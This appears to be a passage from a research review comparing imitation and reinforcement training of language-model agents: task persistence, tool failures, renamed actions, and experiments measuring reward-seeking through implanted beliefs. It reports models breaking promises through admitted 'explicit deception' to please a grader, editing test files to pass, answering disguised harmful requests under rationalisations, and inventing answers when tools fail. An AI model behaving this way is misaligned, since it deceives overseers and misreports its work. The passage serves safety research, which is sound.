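The models were generally more likely to act when the next step was obvious from the context, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a step and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination.

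This may reflect planning rather than habit, since an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a safe has some evidence about what the user asked for and might reasonably act on it. Other actions were harder to justify. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 WebShop responses, and in 920 of them it also wrote that the requirements were missing or unclear. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a judge, decided that all 920 actions depended on the missing details. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, assumed that it must have selected a grey curtain for a reason, and bought the curtain.

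Guessing also led to failures. In a follow-up, the researchers garbled the task instead of deleting it, for instance by removing the rule for which result goes with which box. Agents received the full task if they asked for the missing part, but in 82.2% of 2,250 episodes they never asked. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 84.0% of ScienceWorld episodes with the full task and 52.0% with the garbled one. It asked nothing in 59 of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full task but failed with the garbled one.

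All five are finished models with long and mixed training histories, so these results can't show whether imitation or reward made them act this way.

### The old action under a new task

To see what training contributes, the same researchers fine-tuned seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on recorded runs that included complete task descriptions. They trained each model for 800 SFT steps per environment, then tested checkpoints from each on 458 situations in which a new task had replaced the original one. They replayed each situation and confirmed that the new task was achievable and that the recorded next action was wrong for it. They measured persistence, the share of responses that repeat the recorded action anyway.

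Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld it went from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. Over the same steps, the models came to pay less attention to the task description and more to the current observation. (Attention here is the weight that a network gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one.)

The researchers conclude that SFT makes models less sensitive to the task. Persistence alone doesn't establish this, because it ignores how often the model takes the recorded action when that action is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes the recorded action in 5% of attempts under the original task and 1% under the new one, and that training raises these figures to 80% and 14%. Persistence has risen by 13 points, but the gap between the two tasks has grown from 4 points to 66. The model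 has become much better at the original task and carries some of the trained behavior over to situations where it is wrong. The shift in attention is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the conclusion either, because the tokens after the task description can also carry information about the task.

Other results are harder to explain by growing competence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on runs in which GPT-5.4 restated the task before every action. If models merely lost track of the task, this should have helped, but persistence still rose between step 20 and step 800 in all three environments. The model that wrote that both phones belonged in the safe, then put one in a drawer, had received this training. It had evidently learned to restate the task without always acting on it. Seven actions would have completed the new task, and the researchers checked that they worked.

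More varied training helped mainly in ALFWorld. When Qwen3-8B trained on all three environments together, its persistence in ALFWorld was 7.2%, about half the figure for training on ALFWorld alone. In ScienceWorld and WebShop, its persistence was less than a percentage point lower than after separate training.

### A penalty for ignoring the task

SFT gives a model little reason to check the request when the usual sequence of clicks already predicts the next one. The researchers' remedy, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), adds such a reason. For each training example, it swaps in a similar but different task and measures how well the model predicts the same recorded response. Write L for the average loss per token under the original task and L′ for the loss under the swapped one. The ratio ρ = L′/L is high when the response is much harder to predict under the wrong task, which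 is what we should expect of a model that uses the task. Training then adds

0.3 · max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

to the loss, where ρ₀ is the ratio for the model before fine-tuning.

Suppose the loss starts at 1.0 under the correct task and 1.2 under the wrong one, so ρ₀ is 1.2. After some training, the losses fall to 0.20 and 0.21. The model now predicts the response well given either task, so ρ is only 1.05 and the penalty is 0.3 · log(1.2/1.05), or about 0.04. If the loss under the wrong task had fallen only to 0.30, ρ would be 1.5 and there would be no penalty.

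With this penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action less often than after ordinary SFT. It also completed more tasks of types missing from its training, averaging 47.6% compared with 42.5%. Two other models improved by 5.5 and 3.3 points. The penalty gave almost no benefit when the swapped-in tasks were random rather than similar, perhaps because the model already assigns a low probability to a response about kettles when the request is for curtains, so it learns nothing from the contrast.

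The penalised model still learns entirely by imitation, and nobody scores its results. Any insensitivity that ordinary SFT produces therefore comes at least partly from what the examples and the loss leave unspecified, and a developer can reduce it without a reward.

### The same test after reward training

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps in each environment, which allows a rough comparison with SFT on the same model. The perturbed version in the last column pairs some of the answers that scored below average with different tasks and makes those answers less likely on the new tasks too.

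| Persistence of the old action | Before training | After SFT | After RL | After RL with perturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% | 28.4% |

RL raised persistence in all three environments and reduced attention to the task description. Persistence after RL was lower than after SFT in two environments, but about four times as high in WebShop. The WebShop result would be very surprising if reward reliably made models pursue the user's goal.

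The RL-trained shopping agents also completed 70.4% of tasks in product categories they had never seen, which they could hardly have done while ignoring the requests, so this result is less damning than it looks. Some test situations begin just before a purchase, with the old option already selected, and an agent that trusts its earlier clicks would buy without checking again. That shortcut is reasonable when the request never changes partway through a task, as it presumably never did in training.

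The comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The SFT copies learned from recorded runs and the RL copies from their own attempts, and the two groups also differed in batch size, learning rate and number of steps. The researchers did not match the copies' accuracy and used only one four-billion-parameter model. Their error ranges for persistence also leave out variation between training runs.

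### When a tool stops working

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the tools rather than the user's request. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with GRPO to answer questions about places in Beijing, using twelve tools for tasks such as looking up phone numbers and calculating distances. The untrained model answered 29% of ordinary test questions correctly, the SFT copy 82% and the GRPO copy 91%.

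In the test, one tool failed while a substitute was available. The failed tool returned nothing, an error message, or an error message that named the substitute. The table shows the share of its ordinary accuracy that each copy kept, averaged over three different failing tools.

| What the failed tool returned | Untrained model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| An error message | 76% | 67% | 74% |
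| An error message naming the substitute | 79% | 70% | 98% |

Many questions didn't need the failed tool, so keeping 67% can mean getting nearly all of the affected questions wrong.

When the message named the substitute, the RL copy almost always switched at once. The SFT copy tended to continue its learned sequence as though the call had succeeded, but sometimes followed the advice. In another test, a tool returned a message that it now required "mode=3". The RL copy repeated the call with the new setting, while the SFT copy mentioned the change, invented an explanation for it, and looked up a phone number. Lv and colleagues describe this as the difference between a policy that responds to feedback and one that follows a fixed plan.

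However, the RL copy's advantage nearly vanished when the tool returned nothing. This condition most resembles contingency degradation, because the old call no longer produces the outcome and the model gets no message about what to do instead. A goal-directed agent that knew its tools would notice that it still lacked the distance and try another way to get it. The explicit message is an instruction, and RL made the model very good at obeying corrections. There is little evidence here that RL also made the model better at noticing for itself that an action had stopped working.

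Longer RL training may even have made agents slower to adapt. Lv and colleagues also scored how quickly agents tried something else after a failure, from near 0 for never adapting to 1 for adapting at once. In the test with a failing price tool and plain error messages, the RL copy's score fell from 0.38 after 80 training steps to 0.15 after 280, compared with 0.58 for the untrained model.

When a message named the substitute, the untrained model scored between 0.72 and 1.00 depending on the tool, compared with 0.12 to 0.32 for the SFT copy and about 1.00 for the RL copy. So the model could already follow redirections before fine-tuning. SFT removed most of this ability, while RL preserved and somewhat improved it.

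The two copies probably behaved differently because only the RL copy had to deal with errors during training. The SFT examples were clean runs in which every tool worked, while the RL copy made invalid calls, received error codes, and lost reward if it ignored them. To test how much the examples mattered, Lv and colleagues added disturbed runs to the SFT data, with demonstrations of how to recover. In a separate measurement of redirection, this reduced the accuracy loss after 800 steps from 45.3% to 5.3%. Adding only the runs with unexpected tool feedback reduced it to 3.2%. These runs could include redirections, so the model may have learned only how to reply to a specific kind of message. Still, imitation could clearly teach the behaviour that had seemed to distinguish RL.

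The researchers also reversed the dependencies between tools. For example, a tool that used to turn a phone number into a name now turned a name into a phone number. Each copy kept only 48% of its ordinary accuracy, even though the tool descriptions stated the new order. Both copies also struggled to give up when a necessary tool failed and had no substitute. The SFT copy invented an answer as though the tool had worked, while the RL copy often acknowledged the failure and then invented an answer anyway. In one case the RL copy wrote that the distance tool was unavailable, assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres and submitted that. Every training question had an answer, so inventing answers could be a habit of always answering. It could equally be an attempt to collect reward, since a guess has some chance of being right and nothing in training rewarded a refusal.

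### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The title of a paper by Chu and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, sums up the idea that SFT produces rigid models and RL flexible ones. One of the paper's tasks was a card game in which the model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but the test prompt gave them other values. SFT models did well under the training rule and badly under the new one, while models that received RL after a short round of SFT adapted better.

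Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced SFT's failure and then investigated its cause. Along with the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles when it gave its moves as "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt told it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, it solved none.

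Lin and colleagues then kept the instruction to use numbers but scored the answers as if the old words were still correct. The model now solved 93% of the puzzles. It had kept its skill at Sokoban but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

Varying that part was enough to fix the problem. Lin and colleagues assigned four random words to the moves in each training example and stated the assignment in the prompt, so the model could predict the right word only by reading the assignment. They also trained copies on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. The table gives success rates for the Qwen copies.

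| Training | Sokoban, usual words | Sokoban, numbers | Card game, face cards worth 10 | Card game, face cards worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 61% | 25% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 78% | 70% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 93% | 87% |

The combination of reasoning and varied prompts also did better than RL on larger Sokoban grids and on puzzles with two boxes. The main exception was the card game with five cards, where a Llama model reached 37% with RL and 23% with the best version of SFT. Varied prompts helped, which fits the theoretical prediction that imitation, like RL, encourages models to attend to whatever varies in training.

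But this result favors imitation less than it seems to, because the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on the same tasks. They sampled its answers and kept the correct ones. The best SFT copies were therefore imitating a reward-trained model, a little like the matched clone in the storeroom design, and some of their flexibility may have come from that model's rewards. If so, flexibility learned through RL can pass to another model through examples alone.

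The Sokoban baseline is also an odd test of outcome-based RL because it rewarded imitation. The model received full reward for matching an expert's next move and no extra reward for solving the puzzle. The card game is a fairer comparison because its reward depended mainly on whether the formula was correct.

These experiments, like those of Lv and colleagues and the task-replacement study, trained copies of the same model by reinforcement and by imitation. None of them isolates the effect of reward, because the copies also learned from different answers. Results with varied prompts and recovery examples show how much that difference can matter. Separating the effect of reward from that of the answers would require a matched copy for each RL copy, trained to imitate its answers.

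Lin and colleagues provide further evidence that rigid SFT models lose an ability to follow new instructions that they once had. Early in training, most of the SFT copies' answers followed the new instructions, but this share fell rapidly as training continued. Adding a penalty to keep a copy close to the original model helped it follow new instructions, though varied prompts helped more. Perhaps RL looks flexible in these comparisons mainly because it changes the original model less.

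### New names for old actions

Agents trained to imitate long recorded runs can depend just as much on particular words. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the available actions in 16 environments and left everything else unchanged. "Click" might become "press", or a meaningless symbol with a full description of the action. The prompt always listed the new names.

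Models without this training mostly maintained their performance when the names changed. In WebShop, GPT-3.5 scored 46.0 with the original names and 56.4 and 50.5 with two sets of new ones. AgentLM-70B, which had been trained to imitate recorded runs from the same set of environments, scored 50.2 with the original names but only 2.3 and 0 with the new ones. In ALFWorld, SFT raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 46% to 51% with the original names, but lowered it from 47% to 36.5% with one set of new names and from 52% to 37.5% with the other.

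The failures look much like habits. One agent kept issuing "go to" after the environment had changed the command to "navigate to", despite repeated feedback that the action was invalid. The untrained models almost never used the old names. Because the old command no longer does anything, this is closer to changing what an action does than to making its outcome less valuable. An agent that tracked the consequences of its actions should have dropped the command after a few attempts.

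Gu and colleagues also ran a version in which both the old and new names worked. For each task, they counted the uses of each name, added one to both counts, and divided the old name's count by the new name's. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios over tasks. A result of 1 indicates no preference. In ALFWorld, an AgentLM model with 13 billion parameters scored 15.5, compared with about 1 for untrained models. This preference does no harm, because either name works, but it shows how strongly the training had favoured the old name.

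The preference for the old names varied widely. It was absent in several environments, and more training did not always strengthen it. On a database task, Qwen3-8B at first improved with the original names and got worse with the new ones, but its performance with the new names recovered later in training. In rats, overtraining usually has the opposite effect. The study included no RL-trained copies, so it can show that imitating recorded runs often makes models favor old actions, but not that training with reward would have avoided this.

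### Familiar puzzles with altered conditions

Developers train reasoning models largely by RL to write out long chains of reasoning, so these models should be among the most flexible if RL protects against habits. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 164 altered versions of well-known puzzles and competition mathematics problems. In one, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated this condition as too trivial, interpreted it as "temporarily infertile", and produced the Fibonacci sequence. When told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

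These models had read the altered condition but disregarded it. To separate this from misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the early reasoning took account of the change, then measured accuracy on the attempts that did. On altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B got 49% of these attempts right, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family, got 59% right. QwQ's early reasoning took account of the change slightly more often, in 82% of attempts compared with 76%. QwQ may therefore have been worse at using the changes it had identified, but the error ranges of about seven points either way overlap. The two models also differ in much more than the use of reward.

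Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and the altered problem. In the more advanced reasoning models, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution tended to grow as the reasoning went on. Accuracy held up until this share reached about 40% and then fell steeply. People are better at suppressing an old habit when they have more time to respond, but these models sometimes drifted back to the original solution as they reasoned longer.

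Newer models still make such errors, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which follows from counting the days. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%.

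Every model did worse on the altered riddles. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had the highest overall accuracy, 91%. About nine in ten errors on the altered riddles came from models looking for a trick that was no longer there. The researchers kept extended reasoning off throughout, so it is unclear whether more time would have let these models correct themselves or led to the same result as in the rabbit puzzle.

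Memorisation of the original riddles may explain part of the problem. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model remembered a riddle better, its odds of solving the original were multiplied by 1.43, and its odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. This is a correlation, and the models had been through many kinds of training. Still, a model can memorise a riddle simply by predicting text it has seen many times, so some of this rigidity may come from repetition long before any reinforcement fine-tuning.

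## Experiments that change what the model believes is rewarded

Tests that change the task partly measure obedience, because an agent can adapt by following the new request or error message it reads. They also don't show whether an agent that adapts is acting for the user or for the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research avoided both problems. They changed what a model believed its grader rewards, left the grader out of the test prompt, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. This is the closest anyone has come to running a devaluation test on checkpoints from a large RL run.

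These experiments measure reward-seeking, which is the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Scoring well does not by itself count as reward-seeking. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other aim. It may be very hard to tell the two kinds apart by questioning a model. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that speculates at such length about the purpose of each test that its reasoning "permits nearly any interpretation".

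### Keeping the belief out of the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's belief about the grader is to state the new belief in the prompt. Researchers asked a late checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number, but included stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may disbelieve such a statement, or recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. When Højmark and colleagues added one strange line to a similar prompt, GPT-5.5 went from favouring the grader's stated preferences by 19 and 40 percentage points to slightly disfavouring them.

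They therefore train the belief into the weights, using synthetic document finetuning. They first describe a fictional world where, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotes. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The researchers then train the checkpoint to predict these documents, much as it was first trained on ordinary text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, because the checkpoint could then learn the behaviour by copying it.

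The test prompt then contains an ordinary task. The model has to recall what the grader rewards, and it gets no feedback on its choice, as in an extinction test.

### Why one belief was not enough

Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers Python's compact list comprehensions to for-loops. If it then starts writing comprehensions, it may be seeking the grader's approval, or it may have concluded that users probably like them too.

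Early trials ran into this problem. The researchers had trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then used documents to teach each version what a single authority preferred. Behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the shift whom a version was trying to please. For example, the version trained to please the leadership learned about a fictional EU regulation that favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

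The solution was to give the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while a second copy learns the reverse. A model that follows users' preferences should write loops in the first case and comprehensions in the second. Both copies see equal amounts of text about the grader and users, and both see text about both styles, so greater exposure to the word "comprehension" can't explain a difference between them.

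Let R₁ be the share of answers with comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and R₂ the share from the other copy. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

gap = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

The model leans towards the grader if the gap is positive and towards the other authority if it is negative. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the model may write comprehensions out of habit, give both authorities equal weight, or fail to remember what either wants.

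### A promise that depends on the grader

The o3 checkpoints came from an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In one experiment, one copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. Both copies were then given a coding task that required a file-editing tool, but a supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if the model promised never to use that tool.

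| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

For the late checkpoint, a rate of 87% means odds of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and log-odds of 1.90. A rate of 9% means odds of about 0.099 and log-odds of −2.31. The difference is 1.90 − (−2.31) = 4.21, so swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, compared with about 2 in the early checkpoint.

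Before any document training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards completion. Learning this belief therefore changed little, but learning that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated the behaviour. In one transcript, selected by the researchers, the model describes its plan as "explicit deception" in its reasoning, then carries it out because it expects the grader to check whether the tests pass. A second scenario, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap in the early checkpoint and a large one in the late one.

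Both beliefs lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that seeing so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent, regardless of what the documents said about the grader. Comparing the two copies removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both.

This experiment is a devaluation test if the outcome is a completed task, because the documents changed the value of completing it. If the outcome is the grader's approval, the documents changed which action earns approval, which is closer to changing a contingency. Approval itself never became worthless, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would stop seeking approval if it did.

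### The trend over the training run

A model might have many reasons to keep or break a promise, so Højmark and colleagues also used three choices of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They tested all six possible pairs of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. With three style choices and two directions for each pair, they had to train 36 copies of each of four checkpoints.

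The researchers tested the copies on 14 coding tasks. Ten of these involved a conflict, such as whether to disable a system that monitors the model, but the researchers scored only the style of the code. Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever other authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anyone with a stated preference.

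The trend was clear on short Python exercises and on the promise task, but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. In the dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. The researchers calculate a probability of almost 1 that each grader gap, averaged over all 14 tasks, increased. This calculation accounts for chance variation in the sampled answers, but not for variation between RL runs.

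The document training seems fairly repeatable. When the researchers ran it five times on a smaller model with an earlier recipe, the final rates fell within four percentage points of each other. But any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so entirely new sets of documents might produce more variation.

The team also checked more mundane explanations for the trend. Later checkpoints tend to reason for longer, but the gap was still larger in the late checkpoint when the team compared answers with reasoning of similar length. The gap also grew when they measured it in percentages instead of log-odds. Late in training, the model rated the documents as slightly less realistic than before, but by a similar amount for every authority. The researchers did not test the grader against an authority on programming, such as the official Python style guide. Such a test could have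 shown whether the late checkpoint favours the grader in particular or anything closely associated with code.

### Models trained to exploit their tests

Comparing another model before and after RL gives stronger evidence that reward training can increase this sensitivity. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used RL to train gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks with automated tests. The reward depended only on whether a solution was accepted, and the model learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues ran their belief experiment on this model and on the version from before this training.

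On short Python tasks, the gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, averaged over the three authorities that opposed the grader. After similar training, the gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's impression was that the training had affected this model less strongly.

The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why these models also changed their coding style. But this is an extreme form of RL. Its flawed reward gave the models an incentive to cheat, and training with a more reliable grader might have a much smaller effect.

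### No matching test of imitation

None of these comparisons shows that reward does something imitation can't. The early o3 checkpoint had already gone through some RL, so it is not an imitation baseline. The later checkpoints differ from it in much more than their interest in graders.

The versions of gpt-oss-120b that Højmark and colleagues built to validate their method are more informative here because they were trained only by SFT. The researchers instructed the model to act for one authority, kept the runs in which it did so, and removed the instruction. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if it simply wanted to please that authority, and trained a fresh copy to imitate the result. The table compares the version trained to please the grader with the reward-trained one, based on their use of comprehensions in short Python tasks where the grader's preference conflicts with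 users' preferences.

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Gap in the grader's favour |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29 points |
| SFT on runs that please the grader | 81 points |
| RL on tests that it could exploit | 83 points |

Imitation produced almost as large a gap as reward, so a large gap alone is not evidence that a model learned from reward. However, the imitation examples were chosen to teach this disposition, so ordinary imitation may not have the same effect.

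The version that imitated runs pleasing the leadership also followed the leadership, as intended. The version meant to please users did so on the short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the unmodified model already favoured the grader and the training moved it towards users on every set. Their explanation is reasonable, but a method biased towards the grader would produce the same pattern, so the absolute size of a gap is less trustworthy than a change in it.

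Teaching the same two beliefs to a matched clone of the late o3 checkpoint would show whether the clone breaks its promises just as selectively, but this comparison is missing.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) gives some idea of what matching can reveal, though it used small networks and no graders. SFT and RL with a penalty for leaving the reference model reached the same reward. After SFT, the network still contained a certain piece of information about its input, but its choice among equally rewarded answers had largely stopped depending on that information. A measure of this dependence was 0.15 after SFT and 1.00 after RL with the penalty. RL without the penalty also produced choices that ignored the information, so in this experiment staying close to the original model, rather than reward alone, preserved the dependence.

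### Whether the models remembered the beliefs

When the researchers asked directly, every o3 checkpoint could nearly always identify what the grader preferred. The grader's preferences appeared much less often in the models' reasoning during the coding tasks, and the other authorities' preferences almost never appeared there.

This weakens the claim that the model sides with the grader *against* its developers. A model that remembers only that the grader prefers single quotes isn't knowingly overriding leadership's preference for double quotes. It may even assume that leadership agrees with the grader, which the belief about leadership's preference was meant to rule out. A model can use a belief without writing it down, so the omission doesn't prove that it forgot. But the recorded reasoning gives little sign that it weighed the two preferences against each other.

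The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often. In the ten conflict scenarios, among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning, about 11% of the late checkpoint's answers mentioned an authority's preference, compared with 1% of the early checkpoint's. Better recall might therefore explain part of the growing gap. To check, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the average gap in the grader's favour still grew. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tasks, and some tasks dropped out altogether.

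Poor recall may be a sign of what a model cares about. Three of the altered gpt-oss-120b models correctly stated the preference of an authority they were not trying to please only 27% to 71% of the time. After training on only the documents about that authority, they answered correctly at least 99% of the time. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a model most readily recalls the wishes of whoever it tries to please. If so, the gap in recall reflects both what the model knows at the moment of choice and what it wants, which experimenters with rats try to keep separate.

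### Side effects of the documents

The method assumes that document training changes the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the original and altered models on a broad set of unrelated prompts. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a check of this kind, using factual questions as a control for models fine-tuned to hold opposite beliefs, such as that they were worthy or worthless. Accuracy on these questions differed between positive and negative beliefs by at most 2.5 points in two models, but by up to 5.5 in a third.

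Documents can also change behaviour quickly. Anthropic trained models on documents for or against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) and found that most of the change in the models' hacking came within the first 64 training steps. The honesty documents carry a similar risk because they describe situations much like the promise task. The coding-style documents are less closely related to what the test requires.

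A belief can also be too shallow to affect behaviour where it matters. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites work in which documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable did not stop a model from becoming more broadly misaligned once it learned to hack. Højmark and colleagues adjusted their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so if a new model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the recipe was responsible.

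The version with the beliefs stated in the prompt is a further reason for caution. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader there too, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. The researchers trust the results from the documents more, partly because those results show the increase they expected from theory. That is a weak reason, since the experiment is supposed to establish that increase. Their better reasons are that the late checkpoint was worse at following ordinary instructions and speculated more about being tested, both of which could distort its response to a preference stated in the prompt.

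Document training may have the same problem with more capable models. In about 80,000 answers, the researchers found only one in which a model openly wondered whether its implanted information was a distraction, but they could not detect doubts that models didn't write down. In the comments on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum version of the paper, one of the researchers expects that fake documents may stop working as models get better at noticing false information.

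Most of the tasks were also short and simple, so they can't show whether a model would keep tracking the grader's wishes through days of work. The researchers left out some sources of guidance, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, that might have influenced the model more than the grader did.

### What remains of the habit explanation

If RL had only taught the model to break promises when a task was blocked, both copies of the late checkpoint should have broken their promises about equally often. Their rates differed by 78 percentage points. Unless a side effect of the documents produced that difference, RL must have done more than strengthen a fixed response in the case of this behaviour. The early checkpoint was already slightly sensitive to what it believed was rewarded, so the result doesn't show that RL created this sensitivity from scratch.

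A narrower version of the claim is that RL trains a habit of thinking about the grader. One reader of the forum version suggests that models already have concepts of tests and graders from their initial training, and that RL strengthens these concepts whenever they help to earn reward. On this account, a coding task triggers reasoning about what the grader will approve, and the model writes its code accordingly. The code would change with the model's beliefs about the grader, but the model might keep working out what the grader will approve, and acting on it, out of habit even after approval had lost all value. This account also fits the theoretical argument that RL need not make reward a model's ultimate goal.

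To rule this out, an experimenter would have to devalue approval itself, for example by teaching one copy of the model that scores in a certain setting are discarded unread and another that developers use them. Both copies would still believe that the grader prefers comprehensions. A model that seeks approval for its consequences should write fewer comprehensions if it believes the scores are discarded. If both copies wrote equally many, the experimenter would still have to check that the first one remembered that its scores were discarded.

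RL may also teach a model to respond to particular cues in particular ways, even if the model tracks its grader elsewhere. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the originals. Over 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form rose from 8% to 82%. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for those rewritten as stories.

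The researchers gave the same training to versions of the model that had first learned a set of written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. These versions also learned to answer the disguised requests, and putting the rules back in the prompt did not bring the rate of these answers close to its earlier level. The reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon".

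This looks like a trained response with a justification attached, but a model that sought the grader's approval would also have continued. The grader really had rewarded these answers, and the reminder repeated the rules without giving the model reason to believe that had changed. Contrastive documents could separate the two explanations. If a copy that believed the grader now rewarded refusals still answered the disguised requests, habit would be the more likely cause.

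## Experiments that break the link between answer and reward

The belief experiments changed what a model had learned about its grader but not the rewards. An experimenter can also give out rewards regardless of what the model answers. Schulz did this to one of two otherwise identical copies of a model, and several groups have trained models on mathematics with rewards decided by a coin flip.

### The yoked design

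In 1967 Seligman and Maier gave pairs of dogs in harnesses the same electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. The other dog's panel did nothing, so its shocks ended only when its partner pressed. In a yoked design like this, two subjects get the same outcomes, but only one controls them. A day later, each dog could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned this as well as dogs that had never been shocked, while most of the yoked dogs never learned it.

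The psychologist Russell Church identified a bias in such designs in 1964. Suppose one dog panics after 10 seconds of shock and the other after 20, and each presses its panel just before it would panic. If the first dog has control, the shocks last under 10 seconds and neither dog panics. If the second dog has control, they last nearly 20 seconds and the first dog panics. Only yoked dogs panic, so lack of control seems to harm them even though it has no effect of its own. Testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias, because the dog with control is never at a disadvantage, whichever dog has that role.

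Two copies of a language model start out identical, so the outcomes can't suit one better than the other because of a pre-existing difference. After that, only the experimenter's intervention and random draws can make the copies differ, and the draws don't systematically favour either one.

### Control over rewards and later learning

In Schulz's first experiment, copies of the small open model Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they answered A or B twice. He had already trained the model by imitation to answer B and then A. Each copy then went through 64 updates of eight games each. For the copy with control over its rewards, B-then-A earned a reward nine times in ten and any other sequence one time in ten. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 whenever they answered B first.

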